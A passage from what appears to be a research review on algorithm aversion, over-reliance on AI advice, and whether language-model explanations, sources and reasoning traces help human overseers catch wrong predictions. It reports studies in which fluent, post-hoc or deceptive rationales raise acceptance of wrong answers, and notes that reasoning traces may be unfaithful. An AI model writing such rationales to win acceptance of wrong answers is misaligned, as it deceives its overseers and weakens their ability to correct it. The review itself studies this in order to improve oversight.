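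Seeing an algorithm make errors doesn't always lead people to reject it, either. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) let young adults tie their pay to a human fund manager or an investment algorithm, much as Dietvorst and colleagues had done with forecasts. They found no sign of aversion. Participants cared about returns and had no strong preference for whether a human or an algorithm earned them, possibly because people expect investments to lose money sometimes and so don't see a loss as a malfunction.

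### Explanation as a cure

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, give several reasons why people reject algorithms. People want to stay in charge, they may dislike having a machine judge them, and they may believe that a human expert knows things an algorithm can't. They also forgive human errors more easily, and many don't know why algorithms perform well. Giving people slight control over the forecast helps satisfy their desire to stay in charge. An explanation is the obvious remedy for not knowing why algorithms perform well.

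Michael Yeomans, Anuj Shah, Sendhil Mullainathan and Jon Kleinberg tested this remedy in *Making Sense of Recommendations* (2019). The task, predicting how funny someone would find a joke, should have favoured humans. People rated some jokes, and then a recommender system and other people, sometimes friends or relatives, predicted their ratings of more jokes. The system was more accurate than the humans, including those who knew the person well. Participants still preferred recommendations from humans, partly because they found it easier to understand how a human would choose a joke.

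The researchers then gave some participants a fuller explanation, comparing the system to a poll of thousands of people that shows what kinds of jokes appeal to people with a certain sense of humour. The system could then look for jokes like the ones the participant had enjoyed. People who read this explanation found the system easier to understand and were more willing to use it than people who got only a bare description.

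This is the best case for rationales. People were rejecting the more accurate source, partly because they didn't understand it, and a few true sentences reduced the problem. The explanation was also honest about how the system worked, so in this case there was no trade-off between faithfulness and persuasiveness.

But the explanation described the method and was the same for every joke, so it couldn't have helped anyone spot the bad recommendations. In signal detection terms, it lowered the acceptance threshold, and there is no reason to think it improved sensitivity. Lowering the threshold was enough because the system was better than the alternative. A rationale for a single prediction, such as a paragraph about one student's courses and unpaid fees, could in principle improve sensitivity too, since it gives the overseer something to check. The joke study didn't test this kind of rationale.

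In the business school experiment, even an uninformative explanation would have helped people if it had persuaded them to bet on the model, because switching from their own forecasts to the model's would have earned them about 40 cents more on average.

Explanations could also make people more averse to algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that transparency might put people off by making it obvious that an algorithm will err. For example, a formula that adds up eight facts about a student plainly leaves out a recent illness. A fluent paragraph from a language model can hide such gaps, which makes it better at reducing aversion but more dangerous when the prediction is wrong.

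### When the advice is wrong and people take it anyway

In some experiments, people have been far too willing to take advice from language models. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also get an answer from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked questions that the model almost always got wrong.

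In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, for example by writing "I don't know". Participants who could consult the AI declined 6% of the time. The drop was larger, from 44% to 3%, in a repeat with stored wrong answers, which ruled out technical failures.

Later experiments added money. Some participants gained ten cents for every correct answer, lost ten cents for every wrong one and got nothing for declining. These are the results of the fourth experiment, with wrong answers worked out as the remainder:

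| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

By these figures, a typical participant playing for money would have lost about 3 cents over six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. Participants with access to the AI gave fewer correct answers than those without it, so some of them must have dropped answers that they knew or could have worked out. Over the three experiments that measured it, accuracy without money at stake fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with AI access. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

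The AI's advice influenced participants even when they hadn't asked for it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and when no money was at stake, the share of declined answers fell from 35% to 1%.

For some participants, this was sensible delegation given what they could know, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been, because the advice was usually wrong. Participants didn't know which model they were using or that the researchers had chosen questions it would fail. Some leading models frequently answered five of the six questions correctly, so a person who had used good chatbots might reasonably have expected good advice. Others seem to have been careless, since participants who could lose ten cents asked the AI less often and got more answers right. Even then, they declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

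These experiments are limited as evidence about rationales because the researchers told the model to answer briefly, so the experiments tested answers rather than arguments. They also can't measure sensitivity, because the advice was nearly always wrong. They do establish that an answer can produce a great deal of over-reliance without any supporting reasons.

Another 2026 study, from the Wharton School, did vary whether the AI was right. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people tended to adopt the AI's answers uncritically, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues add that people who consulted the erring AI also became more confident, and that neither money nor time pressure removed the pattern.

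These results seem at odds with Berger and colleagues' pooled data, in which people who disagreed with an AI usually kept their own answer. One difference is that those people already had an answer to defend. Marcoccia and colleagues asked about details few people remember, such as what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, so most of their participants probably had little reason to doubt the AI's suggestion. If that explains the difference, overseers who see the AI's prediction before forming their own view are at greater risk of accepting a wrong one, but no study here tests this directly.

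### Distrust that doesn't protect people

Psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes at City St George's, University of London, tested whether people who say they distrust AI are safe from this, in three experiments with more than 1,250 people. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes the results. Participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a human or an AI, and most preferred the human. They then made a series of real-money investments. For each one, they chose an amount, received advice from a human or an AI at random, and could then change their decision.

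In all three experiments, AI advice influenced people about as much as human advice did. In one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they didn't respond less to the AI's recommendations.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), which appears to be an earlier account of the same research, reported two experiments, with 138 and 578 participants. On a scale from 0 for a strong preference for AI to 100 for a strong preference for a human, the average in the first experiment was about 57, a slight preference for a human. The average weight of advice was 0.43, somewhat above the third or so that Marcoccia and colleagues describe as typical for advice in general. People with a strong preference gave more weight to the adviser they preferred, but preferences made little difference overall, and people's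 stated intention to take the advice was a better predictor.

Other researchers have found similar gaps between what people say and what they do:

- In three experiments with 1,176 participants, *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found that people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more than a financial professional's. When they could choose their adviser, most still picked the professional. Seeing how investments were doing along the way weakened the preference for the AI's advice, which recalls the business school experiment.
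- Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy on everyday moral dilemmas, but that language models persuaded them equally well.

Stated trust probably does predict behaviour to some extent. The "human superiority effect" in the marketing meta-analysis suggests that people often act on their preference for humans, and the Wharton study linked high trust in AI to greater vulnerability. But stated trust is still a poor basis for deciding how much protection an overseer needs, because a sceptical adviser may follow the system's predictions nearly as often as an enthusiastic one. A university that surveyed its advisers, found widespread distrust and added persuasive rationales to overcome it could be trying to fix a reluctance to use the predictions that its advisers don't show in practice.

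Musso and Kappes didn't test whether the investment advice was any good, so we can't tell from their results whether participants should have followed it more or less. To find that out for advisers who use a system, we would have to look at what they accept and how often the system is right.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. The share who chose the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Participants followed the chatbot just as much when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered participants, but less effectively.

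With shifts of 20 and 30 points, the break-even formula implies that such a chatbot improves people's choices only if it promotes the better fund more than about 60% of the time. This threshold assumes that the alternative is no chatbot, and it depends on how many people would have picked the better fund anyway. A customer who hears only the chatbot's case for one fund doesn't know how often it promotes the better one, and can't judge that from how persuasive it is, since it also talked many people into the worse fund.

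## Why does a good explanation make a prediction seem more likely?

A rationale should raise an overseer's confidence if it points to something in the record that they had overlooked. But reasons can also make a wrong claim more convincing, as when the chatbot in the fund experiment persuaded many people to choose the worse of two funds. Psychologists and economists have found several ways this can happen. Most of their experiments didn't involve AI, so they suggest how rationales might mislead an overseer, but not how often they do.

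### Easy reading and a confident tone

People are slightly more likely to believe a statement that is easy to read. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* by showing 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in colours that stood out, like blue and red, and others were in paler colours, like yellow and light blue. The students judged the clear statements true more often than chance would predict, and the pale ones about as often as chance. The colour of the text has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so the extra "true" answers can't have come from better knowledge.

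The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, averaging about 0.49 across 70 studies. We also can't tell from this experiment whether clear prose works the same way as clear colours.

People also seem to learn to associate ease of reading with truth. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, a training phase changed how the two went together, and participants were then less inclined to believe the easier statements. An overseer might similarly learn to trust a system's most fluent rationales less if they often came with wrong predictions, but only if the overseer found out which predictions were wrong.

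Confidence has a similar effect. In Paul Price and Eric Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities were reasonably accurate, while the other's were too extreme. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early account of the research, reports that two thirds of students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser, even though both advisers called the same number of stocks correctly.

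Overconfidence can make an adviser less credible when people see the results. In Sah, Moore and MacCoun's *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013), 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs with help from an adviser, who was on average either 95% or 30% confident. Participants learned the true weight after each of the first five guesses, and they gave low credibility ratings to advisers who had been confident and wrong. In a second study, some participants couldn't check the adviser's accuracy and others had to pay to do so. Confident advisers were then influential whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying an adviser's record of accuracy when the adviser was more confident.

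Not everyone responds to confidence this way. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective people saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. A reflective university adviser might distrust a rationale that never admits doubt. But the university adviser doesn't get prompt feedback, so their situation is much more like the second photograph study than the first.

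### Detail that lowers the odds

Adding detail to a prediction can make it sound more likely while making it less likely. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and since the last term is at most 1, two things can't both happen more often than one of them does. This is the conjunction rule.

The best-known violation is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85%, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

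The same paper has an example closer to AI predictions. In July 1982, the researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47%. The invasion offered a reason for the suspension, and the forecasters rated the two events together more than three times as likely as the suspension alone.

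Much of the error seems to come from the causal link between age and heart attacks. When students judged which was more likely, "Mr F. has had a heart attack" or "Mr F. has had a heart attack and is over 55", 58% chose the longer statement. The share fell to 29% when the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G.

In the tutoring case, suppose a student has a 30% chance of losing their job, a 60% chance of dropping out if they lose it, and a 20% chance of dropping out if they keep it. The overall chance of dropping out is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 32%. The chance that the student will lose the job and drop out is only 18%. An adviser may still find "will lose their job and drop out" more likely than "will drop out", because it gives a cause.

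The rule counts only against added details that are guesses, such as an unconfirmed motive or a job loss that hasn't happened. If the student already owes fees, mentioning the debt adds no new event that has to come true, and it may be good evidence.

How often people make this error depends on the question and who answers it. Critics suggested that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the description to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of participants still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. The error rate was 56% when students chose which description to bet on, and 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Asking how many people fit each description, instead of how probable it is, also reduces the error considerably. The forecasters had less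 chance to notice the error because each saw only one version of the question. Overseers, too, usually see one story and have to judge it by itself.

### Explaining something and feeling informed

People also become more confident in a possibility after explaining why it might be true. Derek Koehler reviewed the experiments on this in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). Koehler proposes that people temporarily assume the possibility is true and check how well it accounts for what they know. This leads them to look for and interpret evidence in ways that favor it over the alternatives.

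An adviser explaining why a student might fail, for example, would look through the student's record for signs of failure and give less attention to passed courses and good attendance, which don't help explain failure. Experimenters generally choose which possibility participants explain, so the extra confidence that comes from explaining it doesn't depend on whether it is true.

Most of this research concerns explanations that people produce themselves, whereas an overseer reads one written by a model. Koehler argued that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. Following someone else's argument is probably such a task. Tešić and Hahn also say research consistently finds that people become more confident in an event when they are given an explanation for it.

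Explanations can also leave people feeling that they understand more than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that required real understanding and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than they had before. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

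In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found across three preregistered studies that people who explained one thing also reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. This casts doubt on the usual interpretation that trying to explain a zipper shows people what they don't know about zippers. Perhaps any difficult explanation makes people more modest. People may still overestimate their understanding, but a drop in someone's rating is weaker evidence of a specific gap than it first seemed.

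Participants in those experiments didn't have to decide whether to trust a prediction. Still, an adviser who reads that unpaid fees "often come before dropping out" could easily feel that they understand the case without knowing whether unpaid fees caused earlier students to drop out, or how many students with unpaid fees graduated.

### Reasons with nothing in them

If reasons persuade partly because they sound like reasons, they should work even when they have no content. Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested this in 1978 by asking people at a photocopier to let an experimenter go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, told others he or she was in a rush, and told the rest "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. The empty reason worked about as well as the real one when the experimenter had only a few pages, but it no longer helped when there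 were more.

The study measured whether people would grant a small favour, not whether they believed anything. Its results suggest that people paid more attention when the favour was larger, although the study is often cited as proof that they respond to the word "because" without thinking.

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) is more directly relevant to rationales. Its nine experiments, with 6,698 people, compared explanations with and without technical terms. One circular explanation for why crushed candy gives off light was, in effect, that crushing candy can produce light. People found it more satisfying, by a little over a third of a standard deviation, when it included colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves". Invented terms such as "dryholysis" also made circular explanations more satisfying.

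Adding jargon to complete explanations, which went through each step from cause to effect, made them no more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the jargon fills it. The advantage of jargon shrank when participants had to answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation. Laypeople can therefore recognise a bad explanation to some extent, but may give it the benefit of the doubt when it sounds expert.

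*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether well-written explanations of AI predictions help with actual tasks. A statistical model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the numbers behind each forecast into a short explanation. Explanations from this setup had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The same two language models then stood in for human readers and made 2,730 judgments, always with the forecast and the data behind it, and sometimes with the explanation too.

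| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, in a separate experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs would affect the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise distorted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

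Only the drop in the last row was statistically significant. For that task, the researchers falsified the household's past electricity use, making the figures too low for cold weeks and too high for warm weeks. The explanations faithfully described how the model had used these false figures, but they made the judges half as likely to notice that something was wrong.

In a signal detection analysis that counts calling a forecast reliable as accepting it, sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, from 1.12 to about 1.08, while the threshold (c) fell from −1.08 to −1.58. The explanations mostly made the judges more willing to call everything reliable. By the break-even formula, this shift would improve overall accuracy if more than about 82% of inputs were normal, as they would be in most real systems. But the gain on normal inputs may be due to chance, and overseers are usually there to catch the rare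 faulty ones.

The evidence that the mere presence of text raised judges' confidence is weaker than Lukassen and colleagues suggest. In one experiment, some judges saw an explanation written for a different week, which the researchers call a placebo. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The increase with the wrong explanation just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.051), so it could be due to chance.

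All the judges were language models, and fairly old ones by late 2026, so these results are only indirect evidence about people. Human readers might respond more to fluent writing, as the researchers suspect, or they might more easily notice that a household's winter electricity use looks far too low.

### Stories fitted to the facts

A rationale can persuade without false facts or empty phrases. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, describe mathematically how someone can mislead an audience that already has all the data. The persuader looks at the data, then proposes a story about how it arose. The audience compares this story with its own and adopts whichever makes the data more likely.

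In their example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded, and an investor must decide whether to back a sixth. Suppose the truth is that every startup had the same unknown chance of success, and that the investor initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of any particular sequence with s successes and f failures is then

s! f! / (s + f + 1)!,

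where 3!, for instance, means 3 × 2 × 1. For two failures followed by three successes, this is 12/720, or 1.7%.

The entrepreneur offers a different story, that something changed after the second failure and only the last three startups matter. This story assumes one unknown success rate for the first two startups and another for the last three. Two failures in a row then have a probability of 1/3 and three successes in a row have a probability of 1/4, so the whole sequence has a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%. That is five times its probability under the true story, even though the entrepreneur's story is false. The false story also raises the forecast for the next startup from 57% to 80%.

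A persuader can often find such a story. If the five results were coin tosses, some story about a single change would fit better than a constant success rate in 26 of the 32 possible sequences. Not all of these stories would support the persuader's conclusion, but there would often be one that did. A longer record doesn't necessarily prevent this, since it offers more places to claim that something changed.

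The investor goes wrong by ignoring that the entrepreneur chose the moment of change after seeing the results, and that such changes may be rare. For both reasons, the story deserves much less weight than its fit suggests, though still some. Suppose the investor instead starts with a 10% chance that there was one change somewhere in the sequence, with each of the four possible moments equally likely. The data then raise the chance of a change to about 20%, and the forecast for the next startup is about 61%.

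Schwartzstein and Sunderam also identify a limit on persuasion. The better a story fits the data, the less surprising it makes them, and unsurprising data give people little reason to change their minds. One successful free throw can't convince anyone that a player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players often make free throws too.

The audience they assume is rather passive. It can't invent its own stories, doesn't discount stories from people with something to gain, and ignores the fact that the persuader can choose a story after seeing the data. They report that the main results still hold when the audience is somewhat more sceptical, but it would take experiments to show whether real people behave this way.

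In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) ran an experiment in which investors and advisers saw ten years of a fictional company's successes and failures, and knew that its chief executive had changed once. Advisers told investors a story about when the change had happened and how likely success was before and after it. Some advisers earned more if investors became too optimistic or too pessimistic, and investors didn't know which kind of adviser they had. When investors had to choose between an adviser's story and the true one, they chose the adviser's 49% of the time.

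Investors checked the stories against the record and believed a story less when it fitted the record badly. But advisers anticipated this and adjusted the parts of the story that investors had no stake in, such as the previous chief executive's success rate, to make their biased forecasts fit the record. Advisers also persuaded investors when both had the same information. Barron and Fries tried three ways to protect investors, and none brought the average investor closer to the truth. Competition helped somewhat, since advisers made less biased claims when they faced a rival story that fitted the record well.

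A language model that writes a *post-hoc explanation*, one produced after the answer is fixed, is in a similar position to these advisers. It has the student's whole record and can select the two failed courses, the unpaid fees or a recent change of subject, depending on which answer it has to justify. The explanation can fit the answer well without any intent to mislead. An adviser who checks each fact against the file will find them all true, but won't learn whether an equally good story could have supported the opposite prediction.

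*Causal Persuasion* (2026) distinguishes naive audiences, who accept any causal story consistent with the data they see, from sophisticated audiences, who accept one only if the data rule out every alternative. Few rationales about a single student would meet the stricter standard. An overseer who insisted on it would reject many good predictions along with the bad ones, so a sensible standard probably lies between the two.

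### When people weigh the argument

The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber are more optimistic about readers. They argue that human reasoning evolved largely for exchanging arguments. They think people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons for their own opinions, but much more discerning when they evaluate other people's reasons, especially for conclusions they don't already accept. If so, an overseer would be well placed to evaluate an AI's argument.

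In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people who are able and motivated to think about a message respond mainly to the strength of its arguments, while others rely on cues such as the source's expertise or the number of arguments. In one of their experiments, students considered a proposal for a compulsory final exam. The quality of the arguments mattered most when the exam might affect them personally, but the source's expertise mattered more when the exam was years away.

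Several of the experiments above fit this view. Barron and Fries found that good explanations persuaded investors more than bad ones, and jargon didn't improve explanations that were already complete. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between a valid and an invalid argument. When the question was about a bet on rolls of a die, 76% picked the valid argument, but 65% picked the invalid one for Linda, even though the valid argument used the same logic. Tversky and Kahneman credit the better result with the die to the gambling setup, which made it easier to see when each bet would pay off.

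This view implies that rationales should help overseers tell right predictions from wrong ones when they know the subject, have time to check the reasons and care about being right. When overseers are rushed or don't know the subject well, rationales should mainly make them accept more predictions, whether right or wrong. Familiarity with AI could also matter, as it seemed to in Spillner and colleagues' dropout experiment.

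Even a careful reader can use arguments to tell right predictions from wrong ones only if the right ones tend to come with better arguments. Suppose 80% of a system's right predictions come with strong arguments, but only 30% of its wrong ones do. An overseer who accepts only the strongly argued predictions will have a d′ (a measure of how well they distinguish right predictions from wrong ones) of about 1.4. If 80% of the wrong predictions also come with strong arguments, the same overseer will have a d′ of zero, however skilled they are at judging arguments.

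## Do language model explanations make people accept more wrong answers?

A language model's arguments for wrong answers can look as good to readers as its arguments for right ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed people answers to factual questions, some with a supporting paragraph, and asked them to rate how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. When responses included a paragraph but no links to sources, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. When they included both a paragraph and links, the averages were 5.99 and 5.44.

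People don't necessarily act on such ratings, so researchers have also measured which answers people accept with and without explanations.

### The early experiments

Doubts about AI explanations predate chatbots. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that explanations had improved decisions only in studies where the AI alone beat both the human and the human-AI team. In such studies, anything that makes people defer to the AI will look like a benefit. They therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as their participants, on three sets of problems. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't increase that gain. They only made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right.

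*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who worked alone, people who saw an AI's predictions and people who also saw reasons for them. The predictions tended to help, but adding reasons brought no further improvement. Max Schemmer and colleagues pooled similar experiments in a 2022 meta-analysis. Laura Marusich and colleagues summarise it in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* as showing that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions more than the prediction alone does.

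Language models replaced those lists of features with fluent paragraphs. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers each judge whether 20 claims were true. Half the claims were false, and other people had written all of them from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. Three groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT paragraph that gave a verdict and argued for it, or both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT paragraphs, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

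| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people who read ChatGPT's explanation did about as well as people who read the passages (74% and 73% correct), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. Nobody saw the verdict without the argument, so the experiment can't show whether the argument misled people or the verdict alone would have.

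Reading arguments for both sides made people more accurate on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong, but 14 points less accurate on the others. ChatGPT was usually right, so overall accuracy fell. If we count agreeing with ChatGPT's original verdict as accepting it, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.74 for people who read one side and 0.76 for people who read both, while the threshold (c) was −0.76 and −0.23 respectively. So the opposing argument made people less inclined to agree with ChatGPT, but no better at telling when it was right. These estimates are rough because each group had only 16 people.

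One example shows why a second argument didn't help more. ChatGPT argued both for and against the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. In the first argument it said he was third, and in the second it correctly said he was fifth. A reader who didn't already know his rank had no way to choose between them.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues included the prediction-only condition that Si and colleagues' study lacked. They preregistered their study and recruited 308 people, who each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta suggested an answer to each question. The researchers had ChatGPT argue for both the right and the wrong answer to every question, so that Theta could suggest either one. Each participant saw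 four right and four wrong answers. Half of the answers came with a paragraph of explanation and half came with links to three web pages, in every combination, so some had both and some had neither. Participants never learned whether they had answered correctly.

The last two columns below are calculated from the acceptance rates.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
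|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. They also made people more confident and less interested in asking follow-up questions, which give an overseer another chance to find errors. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% if it had one.

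The negative d′ values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is because the researchers based the questions on odd facts from children's books and kept only the questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Participants therefore often already found the wrong answer more plausible.

Without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by less than 5, so d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, rose by about 0.17. The standard error of that change is roughly 0.16, so it could easily be chance. By the break-even formula, these explanations would improve decisions as long as the AI was right more than about 30% of the time. But the choice of questions probably makes the explanations look more helpful than they would be on other questions. The right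 answer often contradicted a misconception, so a good argument had plenty of room to raise acceptance, while most people accepted the wrong answers even without an argument, which left less room for an increase. When sources were present, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points and of right ones by 6.5, and the break-even point was about 57%.

Sources had a different effect. When shown without an explanation, they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. They improved d′ by about 0.49, or three standard errors. This is surprising because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Careful people may click more, so opening the sources may not explain the whole difference. The web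 pages were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, and language models don't always supply such good ones.

People also noticed some contradictions. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations for right answers did. According to the one about Brazil, more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. When Si and colleagues' participants correctly rejected ChatGPT's explanation, their most common reason was that it contradicted itself.

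Still, seven in ten people accepted a wrong answer when the paragraph below contained the evidence against it. The contradictions arose by accident and affected only three questions, so those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. ChatGPT wrote these paragraphs in 2024, and if later models contradict themselves less often, overseers will have fewer such clues.

### When the explanation tries harder

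If explanations work by persuading people, more persuasive ones should have a larger effect. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people. Half did a task much like the tutoring case, predicting whether secondary-school students would pass a course based on facts such as study time, absences and the parents' education. The others predicted whether people in a US census earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, which was right about two thirds of the time for students and three quarters for incomes. One group saw only the predictions. The other three also saw explanations written by GPT-4o, which were neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

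The researchers predicted in advance that accuracy would fall as explanations became more persuasive. It didn't, and the differences between the four groups were consistent with chance (p = 0.44). They also expected persuasion to weaken the link between people's confidence and their accuracy, but found no evidence of that.

Marusich and colleagues also predicted that people would follow the AI more as its explanations became more persuasive. People did follow it more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = 0.03). The increase with mildly persuasive explanations didn't reach the usual threshold for significance, and it tapered off with extremely persuasive ones. The researchers suspect that participants found the extreme versions unconvincing because the language was exaggerated and manipulative. Participants also took longer to decide after reading them. People apparently agreed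 with the AI more after neutral explanations than after extremely persuasive ones, so an organisation can't protect its overseers just by removing persuasive language.

Small changes in reliance have little effect on accuracy, which may explain why people followed a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose people accept five more of every hundred right predictions and five more of every hundred wrong ones. If the AI is right 70% of the time, their accuracy rises by only two points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), which an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect.

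Marusich and colleagues suggest another reason. When they separated the cases by whether the AI was right, much of the extra reliance seemed to fall on wrong predictions. If so, explanations made people less discerning, and the extra errors cancelled the benefit of accepting more right predictions. But this comparison was unplanned, and they showed it in a chart without a statistical test. In another unplanned comparison, 30% of participants who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% in the two persuasive groups, but the difference wasn't significant. With neutral explanations, the only kind that clearly increased reliance, 31% were more accurate than the AI, which doesn't suggest any loss of discernment.

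Two features of this experiment may have limited the harm. Participants learned the correct answer after every case, so unlike the university adviser, they could find out how much to trust the AI. The explanations were also good-faith justifications of the model's predictions, whereas deliberately deceptive explanations can be more persuasive than accurate ones. The model's age may matter less. Marusich and colleagues ran the same prompts on newer models and found the predictions and texts similar enough that they wouldn't expect very different results.

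### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Many recent models write out intermediate text before they answer. This *reasoning trace* looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it may not be faithful. The leading American companies generally show users a summary instead of the full trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether traces and summaries help people more than ordinary explanations do.

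The study used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering institutes. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about the problems but would struggle to solve them. Each participant judged the AI's answers to eight problems, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and reasoning traces. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations after the fact, either arguing for the answer or giving reasons for and against it. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

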